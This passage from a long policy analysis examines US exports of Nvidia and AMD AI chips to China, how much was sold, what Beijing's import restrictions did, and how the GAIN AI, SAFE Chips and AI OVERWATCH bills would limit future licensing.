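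Analysts expected the leaders to do little in Miami beyond extending the truce. An extension would again require BIS to postpone the affiliates rule. If the leaders reach no agreement and BIS does nothing by January 10, the rule will return automatically, and American suppliers will again have to check who owns their Chinese customers.

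## What was sold, and what it meant for China's computing power

Nvidia sold far less to China under Trump's two deals than it had hoped or its critics had feared. Between August 2025 and October 2026 it reported about $50 million of licensed H20 sales there, and at most about $3.3 billion of licensed sales of the H200 and related chips. Huang had put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall, so the sales figures reflect Chinese policy as much as American licensing.

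### The H20 before and after the deal

Most of the H20s that China bought arrived before Trump asked for a share of the money. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected in 2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million of them that year for about $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. At that price, Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending in April 2025 came to about 380,000 chips.

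In the following quarter Nvidia sold no H20s to China. Its total revenue from customers with a billing address there fell to $2.8 billion from $3.7 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported. But billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips end up. Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to Singapore that quarter but said the products almost always went elsewhere, and that American companies accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data-center computing products billed there.

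The licenses changed little. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under them, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). That is about 4,000 chips, fewer than the 4,550 that Moolenaar's letter said would be enough for a supercomputer. Large orders never arrived, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call.

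AMD told investors that it made about $390 million from MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, nearly eight times what Nvidia had made from licensed H20s.

### H200 licenses and deliveries

A published rule provided for H200 sales to China, but the first licenses covered only "small amounts" for specific Chinese customers, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter ending July 26, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia said Beijing's restrictions kept it from selling all of them. It took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200s it no longer expected to sell, and after that shipped only a fraction of what the licenses allowed.

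Those shipments made up less than 1 percent of the quarter's $89.0 billion in data-center revenue, so they were worth less than $890 million. In July, the Commerce Department had described H200 exports to China as "minimal," which fits Nvidia's account.

Sales then rose sharply for one quarter. In the three months to October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, about 2 percent of its reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. A year earlier, Hopper sales worldwide had been only about $2 billion a quarter. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, confirmed that the shipments had stopped and left them out of the company's forecast. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

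Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. Hopper also includes the H20, so the amount of computing power sold depends heavily on the split. At $30,000 a chip, the figure used in the tariff examples above, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. At $12,000 a chip, it would buy 200,000 H20s, which together have a lower TPP than 30,000 H200s.

Most of the chips were probably H200s. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress described the previous quarter's licensed shipments to China as H200 products, and the July filing discussed no other licensed chip for China. If all of the $2.4 billion came from H200s, Nvidia sold China up to about 110,000 of them across the two quarters. Even at a lower price of $20,000 each, the total would be about 165,000.

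### How Beijing held back purchases

China's government began discouraging purchases within weeks of the H20's return. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The agency cited proposals in Washington for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

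In September the regulator went beyond advice and told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the Financial Times. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers had stepped up checks on chip shipments at major ports. In January 2026, as BIS was moving to allow H200 exports to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the chip in.

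By the summer Beijing had moved to rationing H200s. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of the chips. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Companies could use the H200s to train models, but officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

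That rule shows that Beijing thought it still needed Nvidia's chips for training. Huawei's products are weakest there because training a large model puts heavy demands on both the chips and the software that coordinates them. Inference is a larger market and an easier one for Chinese chipmakers to win. By reserving it for them, Beijing could protect Huawei's sales and still give its best AI companies some American hardware.

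In CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, one unnamed source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. But Beijing had not approved imports in volume. Three sources said small quantities had also come through intermediaries.

### The chips in Hong Kong

The figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong comes from the same report, which cites two people familiar with the matter. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, more than five times the revenue Nvidia reported from all its licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October. To match that revenue, the chips would have had to sell for about $5,500 each.

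Nvidia may still own some of the chips, since a company usually records revenue only when the customer takes control of the goods. But the $0.4 billion charge looks small if Nvidia was holding billions of dollars' worth of chips that Beijing would not admit. Intermediaries may have bought some of the chips outside the licensing program. The Hong Kong figure may also be too high. Nvidia's filings are better evidence on sales, because the company is legally liable for misstating them, while that figure comes from two people whom Reuters did not name.

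Even if the stockpile is half the reported size, China could add more H200s by letting it through customs than Nvidia has recorded selling to China since the deal.

### What the Treasury can have collected

Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a total for the chip deals. The companies' sales set an upper limit:

| Sales | Revenue | Rate | Most the government can have collected |
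|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, to November 2025 | about $50 million | 15 percent | about $8 million |
| AMD MI308, last quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | 15 percent | about $59 million |
| Nvidia H200, quarter to July 2026 | under $890 million | 25 percent | under $223 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25 percent | $600 million |

The total is just under $0.9 billion, but the real figure is probably much lower. The first two rows assume that the companies paid a share that no regulation required. The last two assume that the import value equaled the full sale price and that every Hopper chip was an H200, which the tariff covers, rather than an H20, which is too weak to fall under it. If the import value was a third of the sale price, the tariff raised less than $0.3 billion.

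Tariffs on chips that Nvidia imported for testing but never delivered would add to this. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had gone through an American laboratory at an import value of $10,000 each, the US government would have collected $1.5 billion. Nvidia's results show no sign of a payment that large.

The upper limit for all the chip deals is less than a tenth of the $11.8 billion of income tax expense that Nvidia recorded in the quarter to July 2026.

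In practice the tariff was a tax on Nvidia, although Trump had presented it as the country's cut of a profitable sale to China. The company told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers. If a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make, which matches Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75 percent, a 25 percent tariff takes another $7,500 and cuts the margin to 50 percent. Kress said in August that the H200 shipments were pulling down the company's margins.

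### A million H20s and a million H200s

A million H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, and a million H200s about 15.8 billion. By this measure, 6.7 million H20s match a million H200s.

The gap is much narrower in memory. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory and the H200 about 4,800, so the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast. The H20 holds 96 gigabytes and the H200 holds 141.

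Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, which fits on either an H20 or an H200. For a single user, the H20 can read the whole model about 57 times a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 69 for the H200. Each token needs only about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total, so the H20 uses less than 3 percent of its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the H200's extra arithmetic capacity would also go unused.

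Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once for all of them, so each added user means more arithmetic but no more reading of weights. In this example the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and beyond that the H200 pulls ahead. Real systems fall short of these limits, partly because the chip also has to store and read back each user's conversation. Training depends much more on arithmetic, so TPP is a better guide there, and the H200's advantage is closer to the full 6.7 times.

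An H20 can therefore do about 15 to 83 percent of the work of an H200, depending on the task. The roughly 380,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025 equaled about 57,000 H200s in TPP but more than 300,000 in memory speed. For some kinds of inference, China gained more computing power in that quarter than from all the licensed sales since.

### Huawei's output and smuggled chips

Huawei is China's largest domestic source of AI chips, and estimates of its output vary widely. Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,800, about four-fifths of the H200's, but it reads its memory more slowly than even the H20. That helps explain why Chinese companies wanted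 the H20 for inference even though Huawei offered a chip with more than five times the TPP.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, over possible export violations.

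The table converts these figures to TPP. It treats the smuggled chips as equal to the H100 or H200 and Huawei's as 910Cs.

| Source of chips | Number | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold in the quarter to April 2025 | about 380,000 | 0.9 billion |
| Licensed H200s sold by October 2026 | up to about 110,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 (median estimate) | 140,000 | 2.2 billion |
| Huawei's output, 2025 (Kessler's ceiling) | 200,000 | 2.6 billion |
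| Huawei's planned output, 2026 | 600,000 | 7.7 billion |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 9.5 billion |

On these numbers, the licensed H200s added less to China's computing power than smugglers may have added in 2024, and less than a quarter of what Huawei hoped to make in 2026. The chips reported in Hong Kong would more than double that year's supply from Huawei if Beijing let them in. The figures cover different periods, so the comparisons are rough, and Huawei's plan may not match what it produced. The table also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

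Prices support the view that supply was short. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with the banned Blackwell chips. Smugglers were evidently getting some chips through, but not enough to hold prices down.

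### What larger sales would have done

The best-known forecasts assumed that China would buy as many chips as Washington allowed. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, which compared the computing power each country would gain from AI chips made in 2026. The institute estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China with no exports and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

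Much of the width of these ranges comes from whether computing power is counted in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell does 4-bit calculations much faster than 8-bit ones, while the H200 gains little from them, so counting in 4-bit makes the American lead look larger. The range with exports also depends on how many chips China would want. The lowest figure, 1.2, is for a scenario in which China buys an enormous number of chips. BIS's cap of half of American sales would have ruled out some of those purchases even if Beijing had not.

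In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, Chris McGuire examined whether China could manage without the imports. Using Huawei's published chip plans and forecasts of its production, he estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Huawei's output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, which is broadly in line with that forecast, although revenue also rises with prices.

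McGuire forecast how far behind China would be on its own, and the Institute for Progress forecast how much of that gap American sales could close. Sales so far have closed very little of it, mainly because Beijing turned the chips down.

### What the record says about the two arguments

Sacks hoped to take customers from Huawei, but that depended on Huawei having unsold chips. The tripling of H200 prices suggests that Chinese companies could not get enough good chips from any supplier. Beijing's rationing also weakens his argument, because it directed H200s to training, where Huawei had the least to offer, and kept them out of inference, where they would have competed most directly with Huawei's chips. Sales on those terms give China computing power while sparing Huawei most of the competition.

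The evidence better supports the claim that Chinese developers want to stay with Nvidia. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The cards run Nvidia's CUDA software, so they would keep developers on the American platform without an H200 license. But the orders may not become sales. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December, and the Chinese government, which has already stopped one Nvidia product at the border, could also stop these cards.

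Nvidia's research spending and the demand for its chips are currently strong evidence against the argument that Chinese revenue pays for American innovation. The company spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025, although it sold China no H20s in the earlier quarter and very few H200s in the later one. Kress said in August that she expected supply to limit Nvidia's growth at least until early 2028, so the company could probably sell to someone else most of what it did not sell to China. The evidence would be weaker if demand elsewhere fell.

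Moolenaar's argument for withholding chips began with China's shortage of them, and he has been right about the shortage so far. Chinese companies paid far more than the old price for a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest. The harm he predicted has been small, though, because the licensed sales were small. Supporters of the deals can fairly say that the H200 policy has not transformed Chinese AI, but its safeguards are not the reason, since Nvidia had unused licenses and Chinese buyers who wanted the chips. Beijing's import controls limited the sales more than the American rules did, and Beijing can relax them whenever it decides that it needs the computing power more than it needs to protect Huawei.

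## The GAIN AI, SAFE Chips and AI OVERWATCH bills

BIS decides how many chips may leave the United States for China, although Beijing controls how many of the licensed chips enter. Three bills introduced in 2025 would take part of BIS's decision away from the executive branch. The GAIN AI Act would have made sellers serve American buyers first. The SAFE Chips Act would have ordered BIS to deny licenses for 30 months for chips above a set level. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the only one of the three that Congress was still advancing in December 2026, would ban sales of the strongest chips and require notice to Congress before BIS licenses weaker ones.

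### GAIN AI: American buyers first

Jim Banks wrote the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act to keep chip shortages from holding back American AI companies. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the bill as requiring major chipmakers to prioritize customers based in the United States. In effect, a company could not ship a chip to China while American buyers were still waiting for it. If Nvidia had 100,000 chips and American orders for 80,000, it could export the other 20,000, provided BIS licensed the sale.

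This design depends on how scarce chips are in the United States and sets no limit on China's computing power. Once American orders were filled, Nvidia could ask to sell China as many chips as it liked, however powerful they were. A rule about orders can also miss competition for factory capacity and memory. Few American buyers want an H20, but making one uses capacity and memory that could go into a chip they do want.

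BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 has similar conditions on American orders and foundry capacity. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) claims credit for this, stating that the rule incorporated GAIN AI's core principles. But because the conditions are in a rule rather than a statute, BIS can remove them without Congress.

### SAFE Chips: refusal for 30 months

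Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports Chips Act on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 deal. The bill would require the Commerce Department to deny licenses to buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for any AI chip more powerful than those they could already obtain, which at the time meant the H20. After 30 months the department could loosen the limit, but it would have to brief Congress a month beforehand.

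This bill left officials the least to decide of the three. It did not require them to assess the buyer or count American orders, and it treated the H200 and Blackwell alike. If Congress had passed it that month, the refusals would have lasted until June 2028. The drawback of this simplicity was that the bill treated a sale of a few hundred H200s to a university the same as a sale of 100,000 to a military supplier.

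### AI OVERWATCH: a ban and a notice

Brian Mast introduced the first version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, on December 18, 2025. Banks and Elizabeth Warren followed with a Senate version, S. 4456, in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would add a new section to ECRA that sorts data-center chips into two groups. BIS could license "covered" chips for China only after giving Congress notice and a set of certifications. It would have to refuse every license for "restricted" chips. A chip falls into a group if it meets any one of that group's tests:

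| Test | Covered: notice and certifications | Restricted: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP combined with performance density | 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | 1,600 with a density of 21 |
| Data speed, in gigabytes a second | Memory 1,400, interconnect 1,100, or 1,700 for both together | No test |
| Chips first sold after January 1, 2026 | Same tests as above | Refused if they meet any of the TPP or density tests for covered chips |

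The bill also covers any chip already in BIS's main control categories for AI hardware. It excludes chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centers. This exclusion protects gaming hardware but also gives sellers a reason to describe a product as something else. The RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 could escape the bill if Nvidia markets them only for workstations.

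The rule in the last row of the table targets chips designed to fall just under American limits, as Nvidia's H800 and then H20 were. Under S. 4456, a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 would automatically be refused a license, while the H200, with more than three times that TPP, could still get one because it went on sale earlier. Khawam (2026) concludes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that companies could no longer design future chips around the rules. The Senate text still leaves them a way to do so, because its refusal rule for new chips has no test for memory speed. Nvidia could launch a successor to the H20 with the same arithmetic performance and faster memory, and BIS could license it after giving notice.

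### What Commerce has to certify

At least 30 days before BIS approves a license for a covered chip, it must send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The period is 60 days if BIS submits them between July 10 and September 7, which covers the summer recess. The documents identify the buyer, the quantity, the chip and every license condition. BIS must also certify that:

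- the sale includes verifiable and enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer has not supported and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of China or another listed country, even indirectly;
- the sale will not harm the American defense industry or the supply of chips and high-bandwidth memory to Americans;
- the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power;
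- the sale will not harm national security.

These certifications are very hard to sign if read literally. Chinese law requires companies to help the security services, and for countries with such laws BIS would have to explain how the license conditions address that threat. Khawam notes that the Pentagon lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company. The certification on computing power is even stricter. If the United States had 1,000 units of computing power and China had 100, a sale of 10 units would cut the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.1 times. The bill sets no minimum reduction that counts, so an official could never approve a sale to China under a literal reading but could approve most of them under a generous one.

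The January 2026 rule puts most of this burden on the exporter, who vouches for the buyer using documents the buyer supplies. S. 4456 would require the government to vouch for the sale and send Congress its supporting analysis, along with an assessment of how the sale would affect the American position in AI models, cloud services and chips. The Director of National Intelligence could add a dissenting assessment.

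S. 4456 also cancels every existing license for covered chips to China. BIS must then deny each new application within one business day until 14 days after the administration submits an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to Congress. If the final defense bill keeps the cancellation, Nvidia would probably need new licenses for any H200s in Hong Kong that it had not yet delivered to a buyer.

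The strategy must include a finding on whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick's main argument for selling was that it would. The strategy has no deadline. An administration that wanted to sell chips would have good reason to file it quickly, but one that wanted to stop all sales could keep the freeze in place by never filing it.

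### Trusted companies abroad

The bill loosens the rules for allies and other permitted countries. A "trusted United States person", in practice a large cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, could send covered chips to most of the world without the usual BIS license, as long as it or a subsidiary owned and controlled the chips once they were running. The exemption excludes Hong Kong, Macau and any country under an American arms embargo.

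Commerce would have 90 days to write the standards. A trusted company could not put the majority of its computing power outside the United States. A company with chips totaling 10 billion TPP, for example, could place up to 5 billion abroad, and would have to add capacity in the United States before placing more overseas. Owners based in China or another listed country could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. It would also need security measures, checks on its customers and annual audits, with a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing.

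The exemption addresses the complaint that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule treated friendly countries as suspects. It does so by keeping American companies in charge of the hardware. It would not help a data-center operator in an allied country that wanted to own its chips, although the bill directs Commerce to consider extending the program to allies.

### How the bill changed

H.R. 6875 as introduced put every chip above the lower thresholds through notice and review, according to *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary by the policy tracker PRIA. The bill's list of countries included Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, which later versions do not name. The House Foreign Affairs Committee added the ban on the strongest chips in January 2026. Mast put the committee's design into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he filed in June for the House defense bill.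 The House passed that bill without comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

| Version | Strongest chips | Weaker chips | Can Congress block a license? | Time limit in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | Notice and review | Notice and review | Yes, by an expedited joint resolution | Thresholds fixed until 18 months after the strategy |
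| House committee, January 2026 | Refusal | Notice and certifications | Yes, by joint resolution | Thresholds fixed until 24 months after the strategy |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | Refusal | Notice and certifications | No procedure | Thresholds fixed until 24 months after the strategy |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Refusal | Notice and certifications | Yes, but not expedited | Thresholds fixed until 24 months after the strategy |
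| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Refusal | Certifications | None in Banks's summary | Ban lasts 18 months |

News reports have described the ban as lasting two years or 18 months, and the difference probably comes from these clauses. S. 4456 puts no end date on the refusals, but for 24 months it limits BIS's power to change the thresholds. After that, BIS could raise the TPP threshold from 21,000 to, say, 40,000, and Blackwell would no longer be a restricted chip. To do so, BIS would need a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee, an updated strategy, 30 days of consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security. So "two years" is roughly how long the bill would keep the executive branch from loosening the ban.

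The Senate defense bill sets a period for the ban itself. Banks's office describes the provision as an 18-month extension of Trump's policy of withholding the most advanced chips. In the original House bill, the 18 months applied to the thresholds, as the 24 months do in S. 4456.

The change could leave Trump little time to loosen the limits before his term ends. If he signs the defense bill in late December 2026, BIS could not change the thresholds in S. 4456 until late December 2028, about a month before he leaves office, even if he files the strategy the same day. A ban of 18 months from signing would end in June 2028, leaving him seven months in which he could allow Blackwell sales himself, though he has said he would wait longer.

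The certifications also appear to have narrowed. Banks's summary of the Senate defense bill lists certifications on American supply, foundry capacity, compliance with existing limits on users and uses, and remote access by unauthorized parties. Those are close to the conditions of the January 2026 rule. The summary omits the certification about the American lead in computing power, the cancellation of existing licenses and the exemption for trusted companies. These may still be in the bill, since a press release can leave out parts of it.

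Negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 4, 2026. Eastland reported that they had made minimal changes to the chip measures and that the ban would cover Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months, as in the Senate version.

### Three chips, three bills

The H20 passes all of AI OVERWATCH's tests of processing performance, two of them narrowly. Its TPP is 2,368 before rounding, just under the 2,400 at which the bill would cover a chip with a performance density of 1.6. At the H20's TPP, the threshold is a density of 3.2, and the H20's 814-square-millimeter processor gives it a density of about 2.9. But the chip reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times the bill's limit of 1,400, and that alone makes it a covered chip.

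The H200 uses a processor of the same size and has a TPP of about 15,800, so its density is about 19. Both figures are well above the lower thresholds but below the upper ones of 21,000 for TPP and 21 for density. The special rule for new chips does not apply because the H200 went on sale before 2026. A Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far over the upper TPP limit.

| Chip | GAIN AI | SAFE Chips | AI OVERWATCH (S. 4456) |
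|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia can export it, because Americans are not waiting for it | BIS can license it, because it set the permitted level in December 2025 | BIS can license it after notice and certifications |
| H200 | Nvidia can export it once it has filled American orders | BIS must refuse for 30 months | BIS can license it after notice and certifications |
| Blackwell B200 | Nvidia cannot export it while Americans are waiting | BIS must refuse for 30 months | BIS must refuse |

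In the GAIN AI column, "can export" means only that the bill would not block the export. BIS would still have to grant a license under its own rules.

The bills differ most on the H200, which Trump agreed to sell. SAFE Chips would have reversed his decision, while AI OVERWATCH would leave the decision to him but require the government to explain it. For now, GAIN AI would have had the same effect on Blackwell sales as the other two bills, since Nvidia expects short supply until at least early 2028, but it would have stopped blocking sales when the shortage ended. Only AI OVERWATCH would add a new procedure for H20 sales.

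### Notice, block and veto

The House versions of AI OVERWATCH copy the procedure for major arms sales. The executive branch notifies Congress of a proposed sale, and Congress has 30 days to stop it with a joint resolution of disapproval. Like ordinary legislation, the resolution has to pass both chambers, and the president can veto it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* nonetheless calls the procedure a congressional veto.

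Congress once had a stronger power over arms sales. Under the procedure it set up in the 1970s, the two chambers could block a sale by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court made that kind of power unusable in INS v. Chadha (1983). The House of Representatives had passed a resolution reversing immigration officials' decision to suspend Jagdish Chadha's deportation, under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that when Congress changes a person's legal rights, it must act through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president. In 1986 Congress rewrote the arms-sale law to require a joint resolution.

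FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed Mast's bill, describes the review as the process used for arms sales since 1976. That is true of the notice but not of the power behind it. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval introduced under the arms-sale law, and none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt was in 1986, when Congress voted against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia and President Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate fell far short of overriding him.

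Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all of them voted to override, they would need at most 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The House committee's 42 to 2 vote for the bill shows that many Republicans want limits on chip sales, but it is harder for them to vote against their own party's president on a sale he has personally approved.

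The deadline for Congress makes it harder to block a license. Under Mast's June text, a resolution blocks a license only if Congress enacts it within 30 days of BIS's notice. The president can hold a bill for ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it. If BIS notified Congress on March 1, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about March 15 to leave a few days for the override votes.

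The text works even less well in summer. A notice sent on July 15 would delay the license for 60 days, until mid-September, but Congress would still have to enact a resolution blocking it by mid-August. Mast's amendment extends the waiting period but not the deadline for the resolution, which looks like a drafting mistake.

Congress can pass a law against a chip sale at any time, but a special procedure can guarantee a vote. The arms-sale law lets even a small group of senators force the full Senate to vote on a resolution that opponents cannot filibuster. PRIA's summary of the original H.R. 6875 mentions an expedited resolution, but Mast's June text has no such rules. Without them, the Senate would normally need 60 votes to end debate, so even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a resolution, which the president could then veto.

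The provision letting Congress block licenses has probably been dropped. S. 4456 has no such procedure, Banks's summary of the Senate defense bill does not mention one, and the House defense bill had no chip provisions. However, the Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, published in December 2026, still described AI OVERWATCH as letting Congress block licenses.

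Its absence may weaken Congress less than it seems, because Congress has most of its influence over arms sales earlier. Khawam explains that the State Department confidentially tells the committees about a planned sale, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Staff ask for briefings, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can place a "hold", which the department usually respects while it negotiates. Reagan's 1986 sale went through only after he dropped Stinger missiles from the package.

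These holds are not legally binding, and in February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed one to sell Israel $8 billion of arms. Khawam doubts that the custom would extend to chips, since it would require the administration to cooperate with a law it had opposed. Through formal notice, opponents would still learn the name of each buyer and the number of chips a month before BIS issued the license. They did not have this information when Trump approved the H200.

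### What a president would have to obey

The ban is AI OVERWATCH's strictest limit on a president. The bill would require BIS to deny every license for a restricted chip, with no waiver even for an emergency. Trump could not allow Blackwell sales in a deal with Xi unless Congress first changed the law or the ban expired. He might try to use the definitions to get around it, for example by treating a product as not intended for data centers, but that would be hard to argue for a chip with a TPP of 36,000.

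The ban on general licenses, which approve a whole class of sales at once, is nearly as firm, because it forces BIS to handle sales one by one. The waiting period is nearly as firm too, because BIS could not issue a license until 30 days after the committees had received the papers. The bill would cancel existing licenses without any action by the president. He could end the freeze that follows by filing the strategy, and the bill does not say how good the strategy must be.

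The certifications are much weaker than they look. Commerce would judge its own work, and courts would rarely check it, because AI OVERWATCH would become part of ECRA, and Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from the usual law for challenging agency decisions. An administration determined to sell H200s could certify that each sale was harmless. The risk of embarrassment would restrain it, because an official would have to sign a statement that a named Chinese company does not help China's army, and the intelligence agencies might hold evidence that it does. From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees that receive those statements.

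For the H200, AI OVERWATCH would mostly give Congress information. SAFE Chips would have restricted the president on both chips for 30 months. GAIN AI would have restricted the sellers, but how much they could export would have depended on the market.

### Objections to the design

A performance threshold written into law can become outdated, and the one in S. 4456 already is. The bill would bar licenses for any new American data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, yet Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,800. Nvidia could keep selling China the older H200 with a license, but it could not sell a new chip that only matched Huawei's. The limit is much too low by the test John Moolenaar proposed in 2025, which would allow American chips to be slightly better than the best Chinese ones.

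Supporters answer that China is falling behind, so at least the upper limit should hold up well. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It also cites his calculation that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Both figures support a ban on Blackwell more than they support the low limit for new chips. The bill does let BIS revise the thresholds after 24 months, and the Senate's 18-month ban would force Congress to revisit the issue even sooner.

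Delay is a lesser problem. ECRA's rules allow up to 90 days to settle a license application, so a 30-day notice could extend that to 120 days, or 150 in summer. BIS could send Congress many proposed licenses at once, so the waits would overlap. Chinese customs has held up the H200 for longer than that. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who co-sponsored S. 4456, called it reckless to let countries like China import such sensitive technology without oversight, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

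The administration's side has mainly objected that the bill takes flexibility away from the president. Some critics argue that it intrudes on his constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam finds that argument weak because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and Congress has imposed similar limits before. The arms-export law bars weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism. The fiscal 1999 defense bill reclassified commercial satellites as weapons and moved their export licensing from Commerce to the State Department, in response to worries about technology reaching China.

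Banks's political reply is that the bill only writes into law what Trump already does. That is true of the ban on Blackwell chips as long as Trump keeps refusing to allow their sale. But Banks also concedes the point in dispute, because the bill would bind the president to a policy he can now change.

Khawam accepts the lack of an emergency waiver because he can think of no emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran. He worries, though, that a ban can outlast its reasons because Congress does not get around to repealing it. He suggests putting the strongest chips through notice and review too, still with no emergency waiver, so that a president could quietly withdraw a sale after hearing that Congress objected. That would let the law adapt as Chinese chips improved. But if a joint resolution were the only way to stop a sale, Trump could also send Blackwell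 chips to China with the support of just 34 senators.

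## Chip tracking, chipmaking tools and rented computing power

AI OVERWATCH deals mainly with the chips that Nvidia and its rivals sell to China under license. Chinese companies also get computing power from smuggled chips, from Huawei, and from American chips that they rent in other countries. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act targets the machines that make Huawei's chips. Congressional leaders cleared all three bills for the defense bill. The administration acted on renting before Congress did, with a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

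### Checking where a chip is

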